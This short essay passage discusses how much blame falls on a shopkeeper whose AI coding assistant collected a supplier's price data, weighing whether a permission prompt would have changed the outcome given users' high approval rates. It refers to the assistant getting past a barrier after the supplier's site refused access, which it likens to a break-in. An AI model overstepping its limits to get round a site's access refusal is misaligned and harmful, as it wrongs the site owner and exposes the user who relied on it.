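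The shopkeeper's share of responsibility should depend on whether a prompt would have made a difference. Claude Code's users approved nearly every request they saw, which suggests that many would have approved a harmful one, though most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the approval rate does not show how often people approve something that looks dangerous. The prompt's wording also matters. If it had asked only whether the assistant could "continue collecting price data", the shopkeeper would probably have said yes, and switching it off would have changed nothing. If it had said that the supplier's site had refused access and asked whether to get past the barrier, a shopkeeper who clicked "yes" would have come close to ordering the break-in.
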